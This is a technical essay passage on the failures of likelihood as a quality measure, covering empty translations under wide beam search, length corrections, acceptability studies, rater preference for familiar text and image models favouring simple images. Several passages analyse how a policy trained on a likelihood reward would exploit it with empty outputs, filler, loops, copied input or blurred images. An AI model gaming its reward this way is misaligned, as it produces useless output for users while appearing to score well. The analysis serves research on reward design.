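Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.001 at the first step. The empty translation then has a log-likelihood of ln 0.001, or −6.9 nats. A correct translation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-likelihood of 20 × ln 0.6, or −10.2 nats. The empty translation is about 27 times as probable, although sampling would produce it only once in a thousand tries. With the same probability of 0.6 per token, a correct translation is more probable than the empty one only if it has 13 tokens or fewer.

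Real models give similar figures. In an example from *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), a German–English model assigns a negative log-probability of about 0.40 nats to each word and 8.94 nats to stopping at once. A 20-word translation totals 8.0 nats, so it is narrowly likelier than the empty output, but a 23-word translation would be less likely. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, the empty translation of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand scores −7.91, higher than the −9.60 for the best 12-token output, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people".

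Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe this as a budget. The probability of stopping at the first step limits how many nats of negative log-probability the whole translation can accumulate before the empty output becomes more likely. The limit gets harder to meet as sentences grow. For a 40-token translation with a probability of 0.6 per token to remain more likely than the empty output, the model would have to give immediate stopping a probability below about 1.3 in a billion. Yoshida and colleagues found that this probability falls only moderately as the source gets longer, when it would have to fall exponentially.

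### Why a wider beam helps and then hurts

An empty translation is complete after one step, so a beam search keeps it only if it ranks high enough among the possible first tokens. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the empty translation ranked 622nd. By the third step the correct translation scored lower than the empty one, but a beam of width 10 would have discarded the empty one by then. A beam of width 1,000 keeps the empty translation and returns it as the output.

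Widening a narrow beam helps at first because the search can recover from a poor early choice. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) reports an English–German test in which BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) reports later experiments in which it peaked at 4. Beyond the peak, the search starts to find translations that stop too soon. In Stahlberg's 2019 example, a wide beam translates "Her husband is a former Tory councillor" into a German sentence that leaves out "Tory".

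Murray and Chiang measured the decline in a Russian–English system, with and without two corrections for length. In the table, the length ratio compares the uncorrected outputs with the human translations. One of the corrections, the word reward, adds a fixed bonus for each token.

| Beam width | BLEU, summed log-likelihood | Length ratio | BLEU, per-token average | BLEU, word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
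| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the uncorrected translations were empty. Practitioners still mostly avoid the problem by keeping beams narrow. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) compares beam widths only up to 7 for two current translation models, and cites the older results as the reason.

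### What the repairs fix, and what they let in

A narrow beam doesn't prevent empty translations when likelihood is the reward. If a policy produces an empty translation once in a thousand tries, it gets a higher reward for that than for a good long one, and training makes empty translations more frequent, so the score itself has to change.

The crudest fix is to set a minimum length. Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This eliminated empty outputs, but many of the most likely translations that remained were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the exploit had moved to outputs near the minimum length.

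Averaging the log-likelihood per token works much better. On the 48.3% of the test set that Stahlberg and Byrne used for this comparison, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But they searched only a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2 times the length of the source, so very long outputs could not appear. A policy in training has no such limit unless someone imposes one. The correct 20-token translation, with a probability of 0.6 per token, averages −0.51 nats. Adding 80 tokens of predictable filler at 0.95 each lowers the sum from −10.2 to −14.3 but raises the average to −0.14.

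Filler can exploit a word reward more than it can exploit averaging. Murray and Chiang tuned the bonus until the outputs were about as long as the human translations, which gave 0.716 nats per token for the Russian–English system at beam width 10. With that bonus, any token whose probability is above about 0.49 raises the score. Filler with a probability of 0.95 per token gains roughly 0.66 nats per token for as long as it continues, whereas under averaging the gain levels off. The right bonus also varied with the language pair and the beam width, so developers have to retune it for each system.

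Neither correction deals with bad outputs of normal length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its input with probability one in a billion, or −20.7 nats. A translation whose tokens each have probability 0.6 becomes less likely than the copy at 41 tokens. Averaging the score over tokens doesn't help, because the two outputs are about equally long. Copying also happens in practice. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language. When a French-to-German system produced French, the output was nearly a copy of the source, with an average BLEU of 85.3 against it.

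The remaining option is to compare only outputs of the same length. For an output x of length L,

log p(x | L) = log p(x) − log p(L).

The last term is the same for every output of that length, so the ranking among them does not change. With the length fixed at that of the human translation, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Yoshida and colleagues searched for exact modes of up to 12 tokens and found them almost always fluent and relevant, provided the length left room for a full sentence. Among translations of the right length, then, the most probable one is usually good. (Open-ended text is different, since it loops even at a fixed length.)

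But someone has to supply the length, and new sentences have no human translation to take it from. Stahlberg notes that translation length is also hard to predict accurately. Letting the policy choose the length would bring the original problem back. The empty output is the only one with length zero, so its probability given that length is 1 and its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible score.

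Yoshida and colleagues also condition on properties other than length. They add to the score a trained classifier's estimate of the log-probability that the finished output will have the property. They tried this on LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, using "good response" as the property. Human raters preferred the result to ordinary beam search output in 55.0% of comparisons and preferred the beam search output in 30.5%. The classifier's labels came from a reward model, so the gain may reflect more than the removal of degenerate text. A policy trained on this score could also exploit the classifier's mistakes.

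### Is an empty mode a model error?

Stahlberg and Byrne regard it as a serious model error, a failure to account for the content of the source, when a model's most likely translation is empty. Murray and Chiang trace the error to the way these models build a sentence one token at a time. If a model overestimates the probability of an ordinary token, low probabilities for later tokens can still make the whole translation unlikely. No tokens follow a stop token, so nothing can offset an overestimate of its probability.

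Training affects how often a model's mode is empty. Many developers use label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. If the target for each correct token is 0.9, the target for a perfect 20-token translation is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the penalty grows with length. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, found empty modes for 64.7% of sentences with label smoothing and 34.9% without it. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that models that can give tokens exactly zero probability also preferred empty outputs much less often.

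Adding machine translations of the training sentences to the data cut Yan and colleagues' rate of empty modes to 0.93%, perhaps because machine translations vary less than human ones. But a low rate is little evidence about the rest of the distribution. Yan and colleagues also searched for each model's ten most probable translations and found that standard models ranked these by quality about as well as chance.

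Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a model by its mode. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models trained without label smoothing. For news text translated between English and German, the distinct translations in those samples covered only 6.9–9.1% of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data and were tested on a different test set, they covered under 1%. Because no single translation has much of the probability, Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary". The empty translation was also rare. Depending on the test set, it appeared for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, and then usually only once in the 1,000 samples. The samples matched the length of human translations reasonably well, while beam search translations were usually shorter.

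Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of sample translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the rest. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so the method doesn't pick it. With only 30 samples, it scored higher than beam search on the language pairs with little data (26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation) and lower on English and German (34.4 against 37.1). Researchers are still developing the method, and *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) justifies it by citing the same faults in the most likely output, including empty outputs and copies of the input. Used as a reward, the method would score an output by its resemblance to what the imitation model typically produces, which is much closer to what a likelihood reward was supposed to measure.

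In a later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be judged as a whole distribution, but also explains why the modes are bad. As in the example of the scientific abstracts, when there are many good outputs, a few bad training examples are enough to make a bad output the mode, even for a perfect model. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar provide the best evidence that the number of good outputs matters. They trained the same kind of network, without label smoothing, to translate and to correct grammar. A faulty sentence has few good corrections, and the grammar model gave its most likely output 40% of the probability on average. Its scores levelled off as the beam widened, while the translation scores dropped sharply.

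This does not settle where the probability of the bad output comes from. A small overestimate of the stop token would also do no harm in grammar correction, where the right answer has a probability of 40%. And if the training data contain no empty translations, any probability the model gives to one is model error. I think both sides have identified a necessary part of the problem. Good translations have to be numerous and long enough for each to be very improbable, and something, whether bad data, label smoothing or imperfect fitting, has to make the empty output slightly more probable than any of them. Better training can reduce the empty output's probability, but the longer the good translations are, the less probability it needs to be the likeliest output.

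### Later language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to language models with seven billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA trained further to answer users. The data for that training always contained full responses, so their remaining empty modes look like model error. Some non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's mode for 46 instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output". LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single right answer, as expected if the number of good outputs affects whether the mode is empty.

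There seem to be no exact searches of much larger models, but wider beams can still hurt recent ones. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens, on 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. When they selected steps by the model's own perplexity, going from a single sample to a beam of width 4 made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B but lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.4 points and Mistral-7B by 3.9. The Llama result is noisy, with a standard error of 3.4 points at that width. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps selected them instead, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

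Perplexity is already averaged per token, so a preference for short outputs can't easily explain the losses. Dalal and colleagues attribute them to noise. If each score equals the step's true quality plus random noise of standard deviation σ, then among n candidates, the best-scoring of the n − 1 wrong steps gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) by luck. A beam of width 4 chooses among 16 candidates, so a correct step has to be better by about 2.3σ to stay ahead.

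## How people rate likely and unlikely sentences

Loops and empty translations have the very highest likelihoods. Among less likely outputs, likelihood might still be a fair guide to what people would accept. Linguists have tested this directly, because their theories of grammar depend on speakers' judgements of which sentences sound right.

### Acceptable but improbable sentences

An acceptable sentence sounds natural to a native speaker. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, explain why acceptability can't simply be high probability. One of their test sentences, about the deadly firepower of Native American hunters, got an average rating of 3.69 out of 4. It occurs once in the British National Corpus, which contains almost 5 million sentences, but a second collection of the same size would almost certainly not contain it, so its probability must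 be much lower than one in 5 million.

Any probability cut-off, however low, rejects almost all acceptable sentences. The probabilities of all sentences add up to one, so at most a million sentences can have a probability above one in a million, but the number of acceptable sentences has no limit.

Still, people produce acceptable sentences far more often than unacceptable ones, so the two properties ought to be related. To measure the relation, Lau and colleagues needed sentences ranging from good to terrible. They took 600 sentences of 8 to 25 words from the corpus and used Google Translate to translate them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Norwegian tended to do the least damage and Japanese the most. The rating of the sentence about the hunters fell from 3.69 to 3.00 after translation through Spanish and to 1.18 after translation through Japanese.

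About ten crowdworkers rated each of the 2,500 test sentences for naturalness on a four-point scale. Long sentences got almost the same ratings as short ones (the correlation between length and rating was −0.13), although length has a large effect on log-likelihood.

The researchers then trained several language models on about 100 million words of text, without any ratings, and compared each sentence's log-likelihood with its average rating. The best model for these sentences was a recurrent neural network, an early kind of neural language model. Its log-likelihoods correlated at 0.32 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of everyone else's.

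### Correcting for rare words and length

"I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but "yak" is a much rarer word, so the second sentence is much less probable. Lau and colleagues tried several corrections for this. The best of those that score the sentence as a whole was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which other researchers had devised for a different task:

SLOR(x) = [log p(x) − log p₁(x)] / |x|

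Here p(x) is the model's probability for the sentence, |x| is the number of words, and p₁(x) is the probability of the words taken singly, which is the product of their overall frequencies. SLOR therefore measures how much more predictable the words are in this sentence than on their own.

Some invented numbers can show what the correction does. Suppose that one word in 20,000 across all text is "cat", one in 2 million is "yak" and one in 20 is "the". After "I saw a", "cat" has a probability of one in 200, while "yak" and "the" each have a probability of one in 20,000.

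| Last word of "I saw a …" | Log-probability in the sentence | Log-probability taken singly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −5.3 | −9.9 | +4.6 |
| yak | −9.9 | −14.5 | +4.6 |
| the | −9.9 | −3.0 | −6.9 |

The words "I saw a" contribute the same amount to each sentence's score. By log-likelihood, "I saw a yak" and "I saw a the" tie, both 4.6 nats below "I saw a cat". By SLOR, the cat and yak sentences tie, and the ungrammatical "I saw a the" scores 2.9 lower per word.

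The correction made a clear difference in all four languages that Lau and colleagues tested. The table gives the recurrent network's correlations with the average human rating. The last column gives the correlation between a single rating and the average of the rest.

| Test sentences | Log-likelihood | Average per word | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
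| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguistics textbook | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The textbook sentences in the last row are short examples that a linguist wrote to illustrate rules of syntax. SLOR did worse on them than plain log-likelihood. Such examples often go wrong at a single word, which can spoil the sentence for a reader while barely changing its average score per word. A much simpler model, which used only pairs of neighbouring words, reached 0.45 when Lau and colleagues scored each sentence by its least predictable word, after allowing for how common that word is.

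SLOR predicts ratings better than log-likelihood does, but it would make a worse reward. If a policy repeats "yak" until the model gives the next "yak" a probability of 0.95, each further copy scores −0.05 + 14.5, or about 14.5 nats. A sensible use of the word in the invented example scored 4.6. Log-likelihood penalizes this repetition only slightly, but SLOR rewards it, and rewards it more when the word is rarer. This problem doesn't show up in the correlations because machine translation seldom produces such sentences.

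Researchers still use SLOR. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) calls it the most robust and successful of the scores that Lau and colleagues tried, and *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses it to control for probability, word frequency and length together. However, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed poorly with the models it tested.

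Larger models need a different correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced SLOR's fixed formula with

[log p(x) − a·log p₁(x) + b] / |x|

and estimated a and b from human ratings. SLOR is the case a = 1, b = 0. They used 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, in matched acceptable and unacceptable pairs, and two families of models with up to 12 billion and 30 billion parameters.

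For every model, the best a was below 1 and the best b was above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both word frequency and length. The new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.33 over log-likelihood and up to 0.17 over SLOR. The 0.17 gain closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the human ratings. All the models needed considerable correction for rare words, but larger ones needed less, apparently because they are better at predicting rare words in contexts where they fit.

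### Probability of the message and of the grammar

Word frequency is part of a more general problem, which *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to want to express its message and on whether they express it grammatically. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people more often have reason to say it. A model that has learned the grammar can therefore still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself". GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since Earth has only one moon.

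If two sentences carry nearly the same message, the message probabilities cancel, so comparing the sentences' probabilities provides information about grammar. Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within matched pairs, the two log-probabilities were correlated, as they should be if a shared message largely determines both. The difference between them also correlated with the difference in human acceptability ratings. Without the matching, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

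A policy rewarded for likelihood can change the content of its output as well as the wording, so it isn't limited to the choices in matched pairs. It can often increase its reward more by switching to a more common message than by correcting its grammar.

### The likelihood trap

Acceptability studies mostly use single sentences that a person wrote or a translation system damaged. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate text written by a language model, including some of its most probable text.

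They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Each prompt was the first 20 words of a document from GPT-2's test data, and each continuation was 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the comparison. They selected 100 continuations from a large number, covering a wide range of log-likelihoods. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". There were 146 of these workers according to the main text, but 136 according to an appendix. The researchers then averaged the ratings over groups of five continuations with similar log-likelihoods.

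Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 nats and fell beyond it. Zhang and colleagues call the falling part the likelihood trap. Their examples show what lies on each side:

- At −229, a prompt about a company's phone menu led to a string of garbled names.
- At −86, the same prompt led to a reasonable sentence about leaving a message or making a call.
- At −23, the continuation soon began to copy the prompt word for word.

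The calculated turning point is −1.94 nats per token. Holtzman and colleagues, also using GPT-2 Large, measured averages of −2.52 for human text and −0.41 for greedy search. The comparison is rough because the prompts and lengths differed, but it suggests that people gave their highest ratings to text somewhat more predictable than human writing and far less predictable than the repetitive loops greedy search produces.

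The exact figure of −58.09 deserves little weight because it comes from 100 short texts and one model, and the raters often disagreed. In a separate check on pairs of continuations, their agreement was about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rise and fall is better supported, because Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, found the same shape with a different version of GPT-2 and different raters.

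If people's ratings rise with likelihood up to the turning point, likelihood capped there might be a good objective. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method they call selective sampling, which discards every text whose log-likelihood is above the cut-off and samples from the rest in proportion to p^(1/β), where p is the text's likelihood and β is below one. Apart from the cut-off, this is the optimal policy for a likelihood reward with an entropy bonus of weight β, so the experiment shows, without any training, what a policy trained on a capped likelihood reward would write.

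Selective sampling did worse than every method it was compared with. At the same level of variety, crowdworkers preferred nucleus sampling and two other methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time to it. They rated nearly 10,000 texts across all the methods, which gave more than 38,000 paired comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the right cut-off depends on the prompt. For some prompts, nearly all of GPT-2's random samples fell below −58.09, and the cut-off changed almost nothing. For others, nearly half the samples were above it, and discarding them left the worse half.

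The other reason is a bigger problem for likelihood as a measure. The researchers paired texts that had the same total log-likelihood, one drawn by plain sampling and the other by sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely at every step. Raters clearly preferred the lower-temperature text. A plausible explanation is that plain sampling can reach the same total by mixing a few absurd tokens with many predictable ones, and readers notice the absurd ones. Any function of the total log-likelihood, including a capped one, would give both texts the same score.

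### The expected amount of information

Information theory offers an explanation for the rise and fall. The information content of a text is its negative log-likelihood, so less likely texts carry more information. A model's entropy is the average information content of the texts it generates when sampled. Meister and colleagues propose the expected information hypothesis, which says that text seems human-like when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. Readers struggle with text that carries too much information and are bored by text that carries too little.

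The texts that satisfy this condition are roughly the typical set. Meister and colleagues don't claim an exact match, because the standard theorems about typical sets assume properties that language models lack. The hypothesis goes beyond the coin example by claiming that people judge quality accordingly, which only an experiment can show.

They generated stories with a medium-sized GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, BART, using seven kinds of search and sampling. For each kind and each task, five people rated 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 7. Raters scored the human-written originals the same way. For stories, the originals came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. To estimate the entropy for each prompt or article, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the model and averaged their information content.

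Human stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated stories were mostly well below it, meaning they were too predictable. Meister and colleagues compared the human story and the three best-rated texts for each prompt with the model's own random samples. A significantly larger share of the human and best-rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy. Texts inside this band also had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

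The evidence covers text with too little information much better than text with too much. Most of the methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the band allows. The garbled continuations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that people dislike very improbable text.

Text inside the band can also be poor. A model's random samples mostly have about the right information content, because the model's entropy is the average information content of its samples. Yet Zhang and colleagues' raters gave plain samples from GPT-2 the lowest scores of any method. Model error explains part of this. GPT-2's samples carry more information per token than human text does, so the model's entropy differs from that of human writing.

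A reward for being close to the entropy would be easy to exploit. Thirty tokens of human text at 2.52 nats each total about 76 nats, and so do fifteen looped tokens at 0.05 nats each followed by fifteen random ones at 5 nats each. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a follow-up to the hypothesis, similarly points out that a very predictable second half doesn't make up for a sentence's very improbable first half. It therefore compares the information in each word with the amount expected at that position. A reward based on this comparison would catch the half-and-half text, but it would no longer depend on the likelihood of the whole text.

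### Raters who prefer familiar text

The expected information hypothesis implies that people should rate text lower when it is more predictable than average. The ratings that developers use to train chat models seem to show the opposite. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. They draw on older findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easy-to-process text to be truer and better.

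They write a rater's reward for an answer x as

r(x) = u(x) + α·log p(x) + noise,

where u is how well the answer does its job, p comes from a language model that has had no chat training, and α is the weight of familiarity. If α is above zero, a likelihood reward is already hidden inside the human ratings.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher log-likelihood per token also got the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in likelihood went from one standard deviation below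 average to one above.

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets and another mixes human and other sources, which weakens the evidence for a human bias. The main result is also open to doubt, because some of what α measures may be a reasonable preference for better writing. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a clumsy sentence is usually less probable than a clear one.

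Whatever its cause, a positive α matters once developers train on the ratings. Under a KL penalty of weight β, a likelihood term of weight α raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, as derived earlier. The formula uses the summed log-likelihood, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, their estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.57/100 = 0.0057. The exponent is then only 1.06 with β = 0.1, but 6.7 with β = 0.001, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. So a mild preference among raters could reduce variety severely or hardly at all, depending on β.

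### Liking familiar text and disliking the likeliest

The two preferences are compatible because the studies covered different ranges of likelihood. Both answers in a HelpSteer pair are usually competent attempts at the task. The difference in their log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token, while text from greedy search differed from human text by 2.1 nats per token in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment. If most answers in preference data lie where the curve found by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues is still rising, people should tend to prefer the more likely answer. Loops lie far beyond the curve's peak, and preference data contain few of them.

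The straight line describes the pairs that people rated but is badly wrong about the text that optimisation would favour. With the estimate of 0.57, a loop at −0.05 nats per token has an advantage of 0.57 × 2.45, or 1.4 in log-odds, over ordinary prose at −2.5. This implies that raters would choose the loop 80% of the time, which no one would expect to happen. Even a strong correlation between likelihood and ratings on ordinary answers is therefore little evidence about whether likelihood is safe to maximise.

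Ratings of single answers also don't capture a drawback of familiar text that appears only over many answers. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is a good reply in most conversations, but a chatbot that gave it at every turn would be useless. Similarly, someone comparing two jokes about coffee can sensibly choose the familiar one, but a model that learns from thousands of such choices may tell everyone the same joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues illustrate their paper with a model that tells the same joke five times in a row. When they asked models for several answers at once with a probability for each, the variety in poems, stories and jokes rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the models could still produce less familiar answers.

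## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures above familiar ones

A likelihood reward depends on the imitation model giving low scores to things unlike its training data. If it doesn't, a policy can raise its reward by acting in ways humans don't. Researchers have tested whether models give these low scores most thoroughly with image models, because they hoped to use likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs (those from a different source than the training data).

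### House numbers that outscore photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used these models to score images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Each image in both collections has 32 × 32 pixels, with a brightness value for each of three colours, or 3,072 values in total.

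The researchers tested three kinds of model. Glow is a normalising flow, which turns an image into random-looking noise by reversible steps. It computes the image's likelihood from the noise and from how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. PixelCNN predicts one brightness value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a code and reconstructs it, which gives only an approximate likelihood. All three gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs, including those in the training data.

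The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of brightness values in the image. Lower figures mean higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
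| Unfamiliar collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| A single flat shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

House numbers scored 1.075 bits per value higher than new photographs, which is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, over an image's 3,072 values. The whole range of scores for house numbers was higher, so the gap didn't come from a few odd images. A flat grey square scored even higher, about 6,120 nats above the average photograph.

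The same happened with other pairs of collections. Glow trained on photographs of celebrities rated house numbers above faces, and Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, rated both house numbers and CIFAR-10 images above ImageNet images. But the effect runs in only one direction, since Glow correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

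Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that, despite these scores, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

### High density where samples never fall

For continuous outputs, a model's likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume. The probability that a sample lands in a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a region with very high density can contain almost no samples if it is small enough. In thousands of dimensions, regions can differ enormously in volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, for example, divides its volume by 2^3,072, or about 10^925.

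Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, where each value varies independently around zero with variance one. The log-density of a point at distance r from the centre is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2)·ln(2π) − r²/2.

The centre has the highest density because r = 0 there. For samples, r² averages 3,072, because each value contributes one on average, so the centre's log-density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats above the samples' average. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so this gap is about 39 standard deviations. Samples lie about 55.4 from the centre, give or take 0.7, and the probability that one falls within half that distance is below 10^−424.

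If the unfamiliar inputs instead come from a Gaussian with the same centre and a quarter of the variance, their r² averages 768. Their log-density under the original model is then on average (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher than that of real samples. Nearly every such input has a higher density than nearly every real sample, although the model would almost never generate one.

When the roles are reversed, the unfamiliar inputs score lower, which reproduces the asymmetry. A model with variance ¼ has log-density −2r² plus a constant. Before the constant is added, its own samples average −1,536 and the wider inputs average −6,144, a difference of 4,608 nats.

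Both models in this example match the distributions of their own data exactly. As with 1,000 flips of a weighted coin, typical samples lie away from the single most likely outcome, and the models assign inputs between the two a higher likelihood than real ones.

### The densest images of a diffusion model

Later researchers looked for the images that a model rates most highly, as others had searched language models for their most likely text. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They ran this process at random partway, then steered it towards the image with the highest probability density that could result. Their practical method finds the exact peak in density only for Gaussian data, but it worked well enough on real images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10,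 none of 512 ordinary samples scored higher than the steered image at any of the noise levels they tried.

With models of larger images, such as faces and churches, the results depended on how much noise remained when the steering began. Steering produced blank images when a lot of noise remained, cartoon-like drawings when a moderate amount did, and blurry pictures when only a little did. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

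Karczewski and colleagues also found a 97% correlation between an image's log-likelihood and how small its file became when compressed. The figure probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs, because six-sevenths of the 1,344 test images had been deliberately blurred. Still, a policy rewarded for likelihood under such a model would learn to produce blank or blurred images, much as a policy rewarded by a video model might learn to keep the scene still.

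### Lower variance or simpler images

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) explained their result by variance, as in the Gaussian example. They approximated the model's log-density around the average image x₀ by its slope and curvature. If the training distribution p* and the unfamiliar distribution q have the same average image, the slope terms cancel, leaving

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½·Tr{∇² log p(x₀)·(Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

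where ∇² log p is the curvature, Σ stands for the variances and covariances of the brightness values, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a simplified version of Glow the relevant curvature is always negative, so inputs that vary less score higher. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance in every colour. The explanation also predicts that fading photographs towards grey should raise their likelihood, and it did.

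But the variances seem too similar to account for a gap of 2,290 nats. If a Gaussian treated every brightness value as independent and matched the variances of CIFAR-10, the smaller variance of house numbers would account for only about 270 nats, based on the figures in Nalisnick and colleagues' paper.

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested the explanation more directly by adding slight random noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below the 0.06262 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the variance explanation predicts almost no change in likelihood. Instead, the house numbers' likelihoods fell below those of the photographs, so variance can't be the main cause.

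Complexity is a better candidate explanation. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used models trained on CIFAR-10 to score twelve collections of images. Flat colours received the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits, clothing and house numbers. Traffic signs and random noise were at or near the bottom. They measured complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression, and this size correlated with log-likelihood at between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. When they simplified noise images by averaging progressively larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at each stage.

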